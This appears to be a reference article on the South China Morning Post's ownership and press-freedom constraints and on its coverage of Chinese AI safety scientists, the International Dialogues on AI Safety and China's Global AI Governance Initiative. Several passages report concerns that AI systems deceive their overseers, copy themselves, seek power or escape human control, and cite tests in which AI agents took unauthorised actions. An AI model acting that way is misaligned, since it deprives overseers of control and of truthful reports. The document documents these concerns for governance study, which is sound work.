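# South China Morning Post reporting on Chinese AI safety views and US–China AI dialogue

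## The newspaper and its AI coverage

The South China Morning Post (SCMP) is an English-language daily newspaper based in Hong Kong. People who study AI safety from outside China often cite it because it reports in English what Chinese scientists, companies and officials say about the dangers of AI, much of which is otherwise available only in Chinese. Most of the citations concern Chinese scientists' warnings about advanced AI, the Chinese government's proposals for governing it, and the talks between Chinese and American officials that began in Geneva in 2024. How far readers can rely on a quotation from the paper depends partly on who owns the paper, what it can legally print in Hong Kong, and the kind of article the quotation comes from.

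Tse Tsan-tai, a writer and inventor, and Alfred Cunningham, a British journalist, published the first edition of the South China Morning Post (SCMP) on 6 November 1903, according to the timeline in the paper's *Our Company*. Rupert Murdoch's News Corp bought the paper in 1986, and the Kerry Group of Robert Kuok, a Malaysian Chinese businessman, became the largest shareholder in 1993. Its traditional readers were the English-speaking elite of Hong Kong, a former British colony. Fortune (2015) noted that Chinese-language dailies may have had more influence in the city, but observers treated shifts in the SCMP's editorial line as a measure of press freedom under Chinese rule.

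The readership is now far wider. The South China Morning Post's *Corporate Overview* reports a "global reach" of 35 million, readers in 190 countries and a staff of more than 650, most of them in Hong Kong. These are the company's own figures, and reach is a much looser measure than audited circulation. The latter averaged about 100,000 copies a day in the first half of 2015, about three-quarters of them in print. The paper has few readers in mainland China, where the authorities block its website, so a Chinese scientist quoted in the SCMP is speaking mainly to foreigners and to Hong Kong.

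### Alibaba's purchase

Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud computing company, announced on 11 December 2015 that it would buy the paper and its sister publications for about US$266 million. It completed the deal the following April. Joseph Tsai, then Alibaba's executive vice-chairman, explained why in Alibaba's *Letter to Readers of the South China Morning Post* (2015). Part of the case was commercial. Alibaba knew digital distribution, the paper had a reputation and a subject that English-speaking readers wanted, and a free website would reach more of them. *Alibaba to Buy Hong Kong's South China Morning Post*, published on Alibaba's own news site, Alizila, gave much the same account.

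The rest of the case was about how the world's press covers China. Tsai wrote that the world needed "a plurality of views" on the country. In an interview reported by Hong Kong Free Press (2015), he complained more bluntly that Western news organisations interpret everything in China in light of its being a communist state. Jack Ma, Alibaba's founder, told the paper that readers deserved a fair chance to understand what was happening in China, according to Chow's summary in *Alibaba's Jack Ma reveals why he bought the South China Morning Post*. Tsai also promised in his letter that day-to-day editorial decisions would be "driven by editors in the newsroom, not in the corporate boardroom."

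Not everyone believed Tsai. Global Voices' *Fears for Hong Kong's Press Freedom Follow Alibaba's Purchase* (2015) reported that a Hong Kong journalists' association took his wish for an alternative to the Western angle as a warning sign, and that users of the Chinese social network Weibo lit virtual candles for the paper. A writer for ChinaFile, an online magazine about China, thought the letter as a whole was close to Beijing's line and seemed to scold worried readers. Such worries predated the sale. Hong Kong Free Press reported that many staff had left earlier in 2015, when critics were already accusing the paper of drifting towards Beijing under the Kuok family.

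Alibaba still owned the SCMP in November 2026. In March 2021 news outlets reported that the Chinese government was pressing the company to give up the paper because of concern about its influence over opinion in Hong Kong. Gary Liu, then the SCMP's chief executive, denied in an internal memo in November 2021 that a sale was planned. More recently Alibaba has sold the department-store chain Intime, its stake in the hypermarket operator Sun Art and, in August 2026, its profitable games studio Lingxi. The Chinese business site Huxiu's *阿里“大生态”退潮，AI成唯一主线* (2026) reviews these disposals and does not list the newspaper among them.

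The SCMP's chief executive reports to a board of Alibaba executives and independent directors. In October 2025 Tammy Tam, editor-in-chief since 2016, became publisher, which brought the editorial and business sides together. Chow Chung-yan, who had interviewed both Tsai and Ma for the paper about the purchase, succeeded her as editor-in-chief.

### Two pressures on the newsroom

Alibaba sold those businesses to concentrate on AI. It aims to reach $100 billion in AI revenue within five years, according to Business Standard's *Alibaba to sell its gaming arm for $1.5 billion* (2026). Huxiu reported that it plans to spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. Alibaba also develops Qwen, a family of AI models that anyone can download and run. Mason (2026), in *Alibaba (NYSE: BABA) Sells Gaming Unit*, put Qwen's downloads at three billion.

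Alibaba's AI business gives the SCMP a different conflict of interest from the political one that worried critics in 2015. When the paper covers American limits on chip exports, proposals to restrict downloadable models, or the safety record of a rival such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, it is covering its owner's business. Its articles about Alibaba usually disclose that Alibaba owns the paper. In articles about AI regulation in general, which concern Alibaba just as much, readers have to remember the connection themselves.

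The other pressure is legal. Beijing imposed a National Security Law on Hong Kong in June 2020, and the city's legislature added a Safeguarding National Security Ordinance in March 2024. Human Rights Watch wrote in *Hong Kong: Beijing Tightens Social Control* that the authorities have since dismantled independent media in the city, and that a measure of June 2026 lets the city's leader designate any criminal act a national security case, which deprives the accused of protections such as the right to bail. Leung (2026) wrote in *Hong Kong court convicts Wall Street Journal publisher of deterring reporter* that forced closures and prosecutions of newsroom leaders had drastically changed the media landscape. Leung was reporting on a case involving a foreign paper, the Wall Street Journal. A magistrate found that its local publisher had deterred a reporter, Selina Cheng, from taking a role in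 the Hong Kong Journalists Association, but acquitted it of dismissing her for that reason.

The 2024 ordinance's definition of state secrets covers some unpublished information about technology or diplomacy whose disclosure would be likely to endanger national security. A Hong Kong reporter who obtained China's negotiating position before a meeting with the Americans, or a confidential government assessment of an AI model, would run a legal risk that a reporter in Washington does not. Reporting a public speech or a signed joint statement carries little of that risk, so the SCMP probably covers what Chinese figures say openly more fully than what officials argue about in private.

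The laws have not kept all criticism of the government out of the paper. In June 2026 Hong Kong's government attacked a Washington Post commentary on the new designation power. The headline of the SCMP's story, *Hong Kong slams Washington Post commentary on national security law changes* (Chen, 2026), led with the government's complaint, but the summary below it included the commentary's criticism and its description of the mechanism as "repressive".

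### The record of complaints

Accusations of self-censorship at the SCMP go back to the 1990s. One of the better documented cases followed the death of the dissident Li Wangyang in June 2012. Wang Xiangwei, then editor-in-chief, reportedly returned to the office after midnight and cut a full story about his death to two paragraphs. Wang first said he had been waiting for more facts, but later conceded that it was a bad decision.

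The most serious complaints about the paper under Alibaba have concerned two interviews. In 2016 it interviewed Zhao Wei, a legal assistant, while Chinese security forces still held her and neither her husband nor her lawyer could reach her. In 2018 it interviewed Gui Minhai while he was detained in China. Magnus Fiskesjö, a Cornell academic and a friend of Gui, wrote afterwards that the SCMP could no longer "be trusted as an independent news organisation".

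Other disputes concerned articles the paper withdrew or declined to run. In 2017 it took down a column that linked an investor to the family of a senior Communist Party leader, citing "multiple unverifiable insinuations", and the columnist, Shirley Yam, resigned. Peter Langan, a former senior editor, said in 2022 that he had quit because the paper rejected his three-month investigation into human rights abuses in Xinjiang. The SCMP replied that the piece had not met its verification and publishing standards. Outsiders cannot settle this dispute without the unpublished article. The New York Times has made the broader charge that top editors rewrote several stories critical of China's leadership.

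Assessments of the paper's standing are mixed. The Chinese University of Hong Kong found in surveys in 2016 and 2019 that the public rated the SCMP the most credible of the city's paid newspapers. The surveys are good evidence of its reputation, but they predate the 2020 security law and support a narrower claim than the company's description of itself as the most trusted news organisation in Hong Kong. Academics who analysed its articles have found that its editorial stance moved closer to the Chinese government's after the sale. A 2021 content analysis concluded that the SCMP promotes China's image abroad more effectively than state media do, because of its tone and style. Other scholars, by contrast, found that it treated mainland Chinese people in a negative or discriminatory way. In 2020 the paper won the grand prize of the Lorenzo Natali awards, a European journalism prize, for a report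 from between the police and the protesters during the 2019 demonstrations.

The individual cases here involve dissidents, leaders' families and Xinjiang, subjects Beijing doesn't want discussed. But Chinese officials raise AI risk themselves, so an editor anxious to please them would have little reason to bury a scientist's warning. Such an editor would have more reason to cover China's official proposals favorably, so a slant is more likely there.

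### Who writes about AI, and in what form

The South China Morning Post's *Andrew Yao* topic feed gives a small sample of the paper's AI coverage. The feed is a machine-readable list of the latest articles tagged with the name of Yao, a Chinese computer scientist and Turing Award winner. Each entry shows the headline, byline, date and opening lines. In a copy from May 2026, the AI stories come from the Tech section and SCMP Plus, a premium service about China. Vincent Chow, Ann Cao and Wency Chen wrote for the Tech section. Josephine Ma wrote for SCMP Plus, as did Coco Feng, Xinmei Shen and Zhao Ziwen, who shared a byline.

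The SCMP's standard article is the news report. Chow's November 2025 story, judging by its opening, covers a panel at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, where Chen Deli, a senior DeepSeek researcher, reaffirmed the company's aim of building artificial general intelligence despite effects on society that might be "dangerous". A report like this is evidence of what a named person said in public on a particular day. It is weaker evidence when the reporter was not there. The SCMP's 2025 story about Qi Xiangdong, the chairman of a Beijing cybersecurity firm, who warned a conference in Fuzhou against over-reliance on AI, attributes his speech to "domestic media reports". The Star carries the full text as *Relying on AI carries risks, cybersecurity expert warns amid China's DeepSeek craze*. The Chinese reports are the better source for Qi's exact words because the English quotations are translations.

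Interviews let a speaker say more, as in Ma's August 2025 piece on Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's risks. They are the newspaper's best evidence of what a person thinks, provided that the person was free to say it, which Zhao and Gui were not.

Explainers collect what is already known. One by Feng, Shen and Zhao, published in July 2025, is about who governs AI. It opens with that year's Paris AI summit, where the United States and Britain refused to join China and more than 60 other countries in signing a declaration. Explainers are useful for chronology, but their facts come from earlier reporting or official documents, which a careful writer would cite instead.

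Two other kinds of article contain opinion, and people outside journalism often confuse them with news. The first is the unsigned editorial, which gives the newspaper's view as an institution. The South China Morning Post's *Sino-US talks on AI are off to positive start*, on the 2024 Geneva meeting, carries a note that editorials represent the paper's views. It is good evidence of how the SCMP wanted readers to see the talks, but not of how they went.

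Outside opinion pieces in the SCMP represent only their writers' views. The paper says who these writers are. For example, it identifies Hitkari, who wrote about Russia and North Korea, as a doctoral candidate at the University of Delhi. If such a piece is cited only as "SCMP", the reader will assume that a newsroom stands behind the claim.

### Finding the articles

The SCMP first put its website behind a paywall in 2002. Alibaba removed the paywall in April 2016, as Tsai had promised, and the paper brought it back in August 2020 in a metered form that allows some free articles. Many people who cite an SCMP article have probably seen only its headline, summary and first few sentences.

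Readers can legitimately get around this. The Star, a Malaysian daily, republishes SCMP stories in full under a syndication arrangement and credits SCMP at the end. The Qi story is one of them, and its second paragraph refers to domestic media reports, which someone who had read only the headline would miss. Libraries also subscribe to commercial databases such as Factiva and ProQuest, which hold the text of the printed paper. The same article can appear under different headlines in print, online and in The Star, so searching by date and a distinctive quotation is more reliable than searching by title.

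The paper's own topic labels are a less reliable guide. Of the ten articles in the May 2026 copy of the South China Morning Post feed for Andrew Yao, six are about North or South Korea, including a possible defence pact between Pyongyang and Moscow and Donald Trump's rebuke of Seoul over the Strait of Hormuz. The other four are about AI, but none of them has Yao's name in its headline or opening lines. The feed includes no explanation of how the labels were assigned. A count of SCMP articles on Yao based on this feed would be meaningless, and totals for "AI safety" or "AI governance" call for the same caution until someone has read the articles.

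## Chinese scientists' warnings and the International Dialogues on AI Safety

Western writers on AI risk often quote the Chinese experts Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan. All three work at Tsinghua University in Beijing and have signed joint statements with Western scientists on the extreme risks of AI. They differ a good deal on how serious the danger is and how soon it will come. The SCMP has covered them unevenly.

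### Three views of the danger

Yao, a theoretical computer scientist, is the most worried. A native of Shanghai, he moved to the United States in 1967, won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, in 2000 and joined Tsinghua in 2004. On 24 June 2025 the SCMP published Vanessa Cai's article about him, "Chinese AI expert warns of 'existential risks' when large models begin to deceive". In the sentence others have quoted from it, Yao predicts that sufficiently intelligent large models will deceive people.

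A month later, Yao gave part of his reasoning to Yicai, a Shanghai business news service. *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* (Jin, 2025) reported his view that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, was arriving faster than expected. He added that AI lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithm design. Computer scientists can often prove that a conventional algorithm will give the right answer before anyone runs it, but they have no such proof for the behaviour of a large model, so they can't rule out deception in advance. Yao proposed safety governance, with Shanghai as one of its world centres, and thought people everywhere could live better if it worked.

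Zhang, an engineer, was president of the search company Baidu before he founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR). In March 2024 he told the China Development Forum, an annual meeting of officials and foreign executives in Beijing, that AI developers should spend 10% of their funds on studying risk. The readily available account of the speech is from Yicai Global, not the SCMP. Zhang thought the risk from the models of the time was manageable. He expected the risk to rise quickly once AI moved from software into robots, drones and brain implants, and again once economic, financial and military systems relied on AI.

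Much of what Zhang says in public is optimistic. In an interview carried by the World Internet Conference (2026), he predicted a two-day working week in about ten years, with no loss of pay. According to Yicai Global's *'ChatGPT Moment' for Physical AI Is About Five Years Away, Expert Says*, he expects a breakthrough in robotics in about five years. Under his scheme, then, the greater risks would come mostly in the 2030s.

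Xue, a public policy scholar, directs Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) and has chaired the expert committee that advises China's science ministry on governing AI. He favours "agile governance", one of the principles his committee published in 2019. The idea is that regulators should start with light rules and revise them often, because they can't foresee what AI will do in a few years.

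Two early SCMP reports quoted Xue on privacy and data governance, and on their own would suggest that he specialised in privacy. Jane Zhang's *Privacy vs social good* quoted a 2019 interview in which he said that police use of facial recognition helps to find pickpockets and lost children. "Let's not rush to pass judgment", he said of the differences between China and the West. The following July, *Data privacy concerns weigh heavily on China’s AI leadership ambitions*, by Minghe Hu and Yujie Xue, reported a conference speech in which he called data governance "a major challenge" and wanted better rules on who owns and uses data.

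By March 2024, Xue was talking about loss of control over AI. *AI Safety in China #13*, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety consultancy Concordia AI, summarised an interview he gave that month to the magazine China Newsweek. He argued that all countries share an interest in keeping control of AI, so they could agree on safety "bottom lines" much as they agree on rules for civil aviation, and leave the ordinary risks of use to national governments. He also called for a ban on military applications. This is compatible with agile governance because domestic rules could stay light alongside a few firm international limits.

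In spring 2026 Xue spoke at an event on Capitol Hill chaired by Senator Bernie Sanders, alongside Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and two Western researchers. Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026) described the event as a joint warning about existential risk and reported that all four speakers considered uncontrollable AI a plausible outcome, not science fiction. Xue's own quoted words are milder. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, quotes him calling existing agreements on AI "fragmented and not as effective as they should be". Zeng said that nobody has a practical way to make superintelligence safe enough. The video is a more reliable source for Xue's remarks than the machine transcript in FindTube's *The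 Existential Threat of AI and the Need for International Cooperation*, which gives his name as "Schue Lan" and his university as "Chinwa University".

That July he discussed AI's risks and China's responsibilities in an interview in People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper. Pekingnology (2026), an English-language newsletter, translated the interview, whose headline was about AI's challenge to human agency.

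### From Ditchley Park to London

Yao and Zhang founded the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) with Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of neural networks, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that takes no money from corporate AI labs, organises the dialogues, according to FAR.AI's page *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. By June 2026 the group had met five times.

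| Meeting | Date | Hosts | Chinese signatories include |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford | October 2023 | Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR AI, Ditchley Foundation | Yao, Zhang, Zeng Yi |
| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 | Safe AI Forum, Beijing Academy of AI | Yao, Zhang, Xue, former vice foreign minister Fu Ying |
| Venice | 5–8 September 2024 | Safe AI Forum, Berggruen Institute | Yao, Xue, Fu Ying, Tang Jie of the AI company Zhipu |
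| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | Safe AI Forum, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Yao, Zhang, Xue, Fu Ying |
| London | 17–19 April 2026 | Safe AI Forum, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Yao, Zhang |

Zhang attended the Venice meeting, but the organisers' lists differ on whether he signed. FAR.AI's page marks him as a signatory, while IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* leaves him out.

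Days before Britain's AI Safety Summit, the 19 signatories at Ditchley Park wrote that AI may pose an existential risk "in the coming decades". CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) has the full text. The scientists wanted governments to require independent audits and the registration of models above a certain capability, including open-source copies. They also wanted any system that crossed certain red lines to be shut down immediately, but did not specify the lines. They asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budget on safety. Zhang signed this five months before he proposed 10% in Beijing. Concordia AI noted this gap and the same one for Zhang Hongjiang, founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, who suggested 10 or 15%. Of the two, it was Zhang Hongjiang who justified the spending by the possibility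 of human extinction.

In Beijing 24 people signed a statement that spelled the red lines out. According to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), these are the limits for any AI system:

- Autonomous replication or improvement: it must not be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". This covers exact copies and also new systems "of similar or greater abilities".
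- Power seeking: it must not "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence".
- Assisting weapon development: it must not "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction", nor may it "violate the biological or chemical weapons convention".
- Cyberattacks: it must not have the capacity for carrying out, without human direction, cyberattacks that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm".
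- Deception: it must not be able to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" either its "likelihood or capability to cross any of the preceding red lines".

The signatories called the list incomplete. The rules on copying, cyberattacks and deception cover what a system can do, so a tester can in principle check for these abilities before release. The rule on power seeking covers conduct and depends on the word "unduly", which the signatories did not define. For enforcement, they proposed making a country's access to global markets depend on an international audit of its AI rules, and requiring developers to show that their systems would not cross the lines. They also repeated the call for a third of research spending to go to safety.

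On the second day the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) reports that officials "expressed enthusiasm", but this is the organisers' account and doesn't name the officials. Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu, and Li Hang, ByteDance's head of research, also signed, though as Concordia AI pointed out, this didn't commit their companies to anything.

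The Venice meeting was about institutions. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposed an international body through which national safety authorities would agree on model registration, incident reporting and emergency plans. Developers whose models passed set capability thresholds would have to submit a "safety case", a quantitative argument strong enough to convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Governments and philanthropists would pay for research on verification, so that states could check each other's claims about their AI.

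The Shanghai statement, which came a month after Cai's article on Yao, focused on deception. The signatories wrote that some current systems already show the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". They asked for mandatory safety testing and monitoring, red lines that outsiders can verify, and systems designed to be safe from the start. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) noted the change of tense, since earlier statements had placed such risks largely in the future.

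The London statement is narrower and more urgent. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints it in both languages. The scientists expected groups with few resources to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and biological misuse to follow soon after. They called on governments and developers to agree on capability thresholds that trigger testing and delayed release, and to make them legally binding. They also wanted compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and similar material. Loss of control appears only near the end, as one of the broader future risks. The scientists said frontier systems could already find and exploit flaws in every major operating system, which is close to, and perhaps over, the red line on cyberattacks set in Beijing.

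The English and Chinese versions of the London text give different figures for what is at stake. The English refers to "trillions of dollars and millions of lives", while the Chinese, labelled an official translation, refers to hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. The difference hardly affects the argument, but it matters to anyone quoting the figures.

### Who reported the meetings

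Web searches turn up no SCMP report on any of the five meetings. The paper may have covered one, since its paywall hides much of its text from search engines, but other outlets are more practical sources. The Financial Times obtained the Beijing statement within days, and Slashdot's *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks* relayed its report to a technical audience. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* (2024) quoted several of the red lines. Futurism covered the Venice meeting and complained that the scientists were vague about what the risks were and how they would arise. That criticism is fair if the Venice text is read alone, but the text refers readers to the Beijing red lines.

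Yicai Global's *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC* reported that Hinton had signed the Shanghai statement. Jin wrongly called the statement the first global call to keep AI under human control; the Ditchley Park signatories had asked for sufficient human control in 2023. Concordia AI's account is much fuller, but its chief executive, Brian Tse, was a signatory. Yao's own institute, Tsinghua IIIS, gives a short English summary of the London statement in *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The statements are free to read, so readers don't need newspaper coverage to learn what the scientists agreed.

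### Tracing a quotation from Yao

Writers do rely on the SCMP for what Yao said when speaking for himself. MIRI, which campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence, compiled its July 2026 memo to show that China is willing to cooperate on AI. The memo quotes Yao as saying, "Once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people", and its footnote cites only Cai's article.

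The memo doesn't record where Yao was speaking, to whom or in which language, and a Chinese-language search did not locate the event. Cai's full text is the obvious place to look for details of the event, and a Chinese recording or transcript would settle the wording. For now, the English sentence rests on a single newspaper article and may be a translation. If Yao spoke Chinese, "will" is less certain than it looks, because the usual auxiliary, *hui*, can also mean "can" or "is liable to".

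His other statements support the concern about deception but not the certainty. In the Shanghai statement, which he signed a month later, the scientists wrote that advanced future systems "may deceive humans and escape our control". When he spoke to Yicai that July, he attributed the argument that people might lose control of AGI to "several experts". The SCMP quotation is therefore good evidence that Yao worries about deception, but weak evidence that he considers it inevitable.

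In the same passage, MIRI also misdated the founding of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). It said Yao's warning came "not long after" the founding, which it placed in June 2025, but according to Concordia AI the association debuted at the Paris AI summit in February. MIRI may have taken the June date from the Carnegie Endowment study it cites on the association's leaders, which came out that month.

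### How far the three represent China

A sceptic can say that foreigners keep hearing from the same few people. Yao, Zhang and Xue sit on the steering committee of Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), in their individual capacities. Finding their names there, on the IDAIS statements and in the SCMP does not amount to three independent signs of Chinese opinion.

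Other Chinese experts have also set different priorities. In March 2024, the month of the Beijing meeting, a group of legal scholars published a draft national AI law. It would require registration and annual testing of "critical" AI systems but exempt free open-source models, which the Ditchley Park signatories had specifically wanted registered. That same month, China's main science foundation announced AI grants. Their "safety or security" topics were mostly data poisoning and similar attacks, and Concordia AI saw little new funding for making models do what their designers intend.

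But several signatories have links to China's government or Party leadership. Xue has advised a ministry for years, and Fu Ying was a senior diplomat. In July 2025 Yao joined Hinton at a meeting with Chen Jining, Shanghai's Party secretary and a member of the Politburo, the 24 officials at the top of the Party. Two people who signed in Shanghai work at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which helps write the country's AI standards.

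Similar warnings come from people who did not sign. In July 2025, Zheng Nanning, an engineer who had briefed the Politburo on AI that April, told the World AI Conference that systems in charge of their own training could exceed human control. State media also print such views. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) is an interview in which Zeng Yi argues for putting safety first, with a note that the views are not necessarily the newspaper's.

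CnAISDA, a coalition of existing institutions that presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, is the best evidence of official backing. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) described it in the Carnegie study as a safety institute that some of China's top AI thinkers built for themselves. MIRI, citing them, lists Yao, Xue and Zeng among CnAISDA's leaders. In July 2025, CnAISDA ran the conference's first plenary devoted to AI safety. Huo Fupeng, who heads a centre under the state planning commission, said at the session that several institutions had set up CnAISDA "with the support of the government". This was the first time an official had publicly confirmed that support.

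Its results so far are modest. The plenary released a revised set of voluntary safety commitments, and the number of signatory companies rose from 17 to 22. The companies promised to prevent risks in "frontier fields" without defining the term, and Concordia AI found their published practices generic. China's leaders evidently allow these scientists to warn about loss of control and help them do so abroad, but there is no comparable evidence that Beijing would accept the registration, outside audits or research quotas that the scientists have endorsed.

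Dong Ting, a security scholar at Tsinghua, doubts that shared warnings lead to cooperation. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, Dong (2025) argued that defining AI risk has become "a new arena for international competition". Americans stress existential risk from frontier models, she wrote, which casts their own companies as indispensable. Europeans stress ethics, where they have regulatory experience. China calls AI safety a "global public good", which challenges Western dominance. She advised giving up on a single global framework and letting different systems of governance compete and learn from one another.

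Her argument helps to explain why five statements have produced no treaty, but it fits the scientists less well. In 2023 Yao and Zhang, alongside Bengio and Russell, signed a document that used both the supposedly American language of existential risk and the supposedly Chinese phrase "global public good". Dong does not dismiss the danger either. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, August 2026) cites British tests in which AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions as a sign of how hard capable systems are to control.

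## The Global AI Governance Initiative

Xi Jinping, China's leader, announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, two weeks before Britain's AI Safety Summit. He was speaking in Beijing at the third Belt and Road Forum, a gathering of governments that take part in China's overseas infrastructure programme. The Chinese Foreign Ministry said in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) that AI brings "hard-to-predict risks and challenges" and needs a global response. The Initiative followed three earlier Chinese proposals for reordering world affairs, on development (2021), security (2022) and civilisation (March 2023).

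### What China proposed

The Chinese Foreign Ministry's official English version, *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), has a short preamble and eleven proposals. The first is that AI should increase human wellbeing and help with problems such as climate change. The second, on sovereignty, is that companies supplying AI abroad should obey local law, and that nobody should use AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another country's affairs.

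Two of the proposals are mainly about access to technology. Every country should be equally free to build and use AI, whatever its "size, strength, or social system", and developers should share it as open source. China opposes both "exclusive groups" that hold other countries back and disruption of the AI supply chain through monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures". Developing countries should get assistance and a larger say in governance. China also supports discussions within the United Nations framework on setting up an international institution to govern AI.

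The initiative's main safety proposal is a testing system based on levels of risk, with stricter management for some levels than others. Under the initiative, developers should make AI more explainable and predictable, ensure that it "always remains under human control", and build it so that others can review, monitor and trace it. The initiative also calls for joint work against misuse by terrorists and criminals, caution with military AI, and the use of AI to prevent AI risks. The remaining proposals cover privacy, discrimination, ethics and decisions by consensus.

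The text's safety provisions do not define the risk levels, name a tester or set any consequence for a developer whose system fails. The scientists who met at Ditchley Park that month were much more specific, calling for independent audits, registration and immediate shutdown. China's complaints about access are more specific than its safety proposals because they describe conduct it wants other governments to stop.

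The initiative's proposals are not binding. China introduced them with "we would like to suggest", and almost every one uses "should". Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, sent the text to the Secretary-General "for your reference" in his *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023). He asked for it to be circulated as a General Assembly document. Circulating a document requires no vote and creates no obligation.

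The Initiative has no legal force, but it can still shape technical standards. SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standards policy, reported on a meeting of China's cybersecurity standards committee two weeks after the announcement. At the meeting, Gao Lin of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, proposed that the committee use the Initiative as a guiding framework for developing standards and make it a key part of international exchanges.

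### How the SCMP presented it

The SCMP's headline described a Chinese AI framework "urging equal rights and opportunities" for all nations. An unofficial copy of the article, *Belt and road forum*, is online with a false date of June 2024 and may be missing its opening. The quotations are probably accurate, since the privacy professionals' association IAPP credited several of them to the SCMP the day after the announcement, in *China launches Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). Anyone quoting the article should still check the SCMP's own page.

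| Provision in the official text | Mainly about | In the copy of the SCMP article |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People-centred AI, help with climate change | Human benefit | Yes |
| No manipulation of opinion or interference abroad | Sovereignty | Yes, quoted |
| Equal rights to develop AI | Access | Yes, quoted |
| Opposition to exclusive groups and coercive measures | Access | Yes, quoted |
| Open-source sharing | Access | No |
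| A larger voice for developing countries | Access | Yes, quoted |
| Action against misuse by terrorists and criminals | Safety | Yes |
| Prudence in military AI | Safety | No |
| Testing by level of risk | Safety | No |
| Human control | Safety | No |
| Talks on a UN institution | Governance | No |

The article put the announcement in the context of the latest American restrictions on advanced chips and chipmaking tools. This helped because the official text never names the United States, and a reader who hadn't followed the dispute would not know what "unilateral coercive measures" meant. The SCMP also pointed out that Beijing often accuses Washington of forming clubs to contain it. But the article left out the plan for testing by level of risk, which even Global Times, a nationalist state newspaper, reported. A reader interested in AI safety would have thought the Initiative was a protest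 about chips with some general remarks on ethics attached.

Beijing would very likely have included this complaint in the initiative even without that month's chip rules, though they made it more topical. In *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance*, a guest column for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Sihao Huang, then a doctoral candidate at Oxford, traced the complaint back well before the rules. According to Huang, the Foreign Ministry denounced the "malicious obstruction" of other countries' technology in a position paper of November 2022. Zhang Jun attacked "exclusive small clubs" at the UN Security Council in July 2023.

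Huang gave safety much more weight than the SCMP did. He found three Chinese priorities in the Initiative: access, sovereignty and security. He compared the passages on testing and human control with British, American and EU proposals, and thought that shared worries about frontier models offered the best chance of serious talks. He also noticed that the official English version translated *anquan*, which means both "safety" and "security", as "security", where earlier statements had used "safety". An English reader searching the text for "safety" would therefore miss most of the relevant passages.

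Huang was skeptical of the promises, noting that in 2021 China signed a UNESCO declaration calling for an end to mass surveillance, which would have banned some of its own practices. ChinaTalk's editor added that the call for open source was awkward because the Chinese internet regulator had recently blocked Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models.

The SCMP left out the passages on testing and human control, which were the most likely to impress foreigners on the eve of the British summit. Its choices look more like ordinary news judgement than an attempt to flatter Beijing, since a clash with Washington makes a better story than tiered risk management. International Business Times also put "equal rights" in its first sentence. Still, the copy of the SCMP article quotes no critic of the plan, and it repeats China's opposition to manipulating public opinion without mentioning censorship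 in China.

### From an action plan to an organisation

On 26 July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang wanted the body to help coordinate AI regulation and offered to share China's products and experience with the "Global South" (developing countries), according to w.media's *China proposes global AI governance and open source sharing* (2025), which drew on Reuters. Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* (2025) reported that Li repeated the 2023 wording on human control.

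China also published a 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan. A China Daily commentary said the plan's main attractions were open-source cooperation, infrastructure and wider access, and that these were tailored to developing countries and the BRICS group of large emerging economies.

The SCMP published at least two articles on AI governance that month, both with headlines that present the subject as a contest between two powers. "Artificial intelligence oversight divides China, US policymakers", an explainer by Feng, Shen and Zhao, gives useful background on the disagreement but came out on 3 July, three weeks before the action plan. On 25 July, Ann Cao and Wency Chen previewed the Shanghai conference under a headline about a "US-China face-off in heated race for AI supremacy". They also reported the conference's official theme, "Global Solidarity in the AI Era", and its governance meeting,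 according to the article's entry in the SCMP feed.

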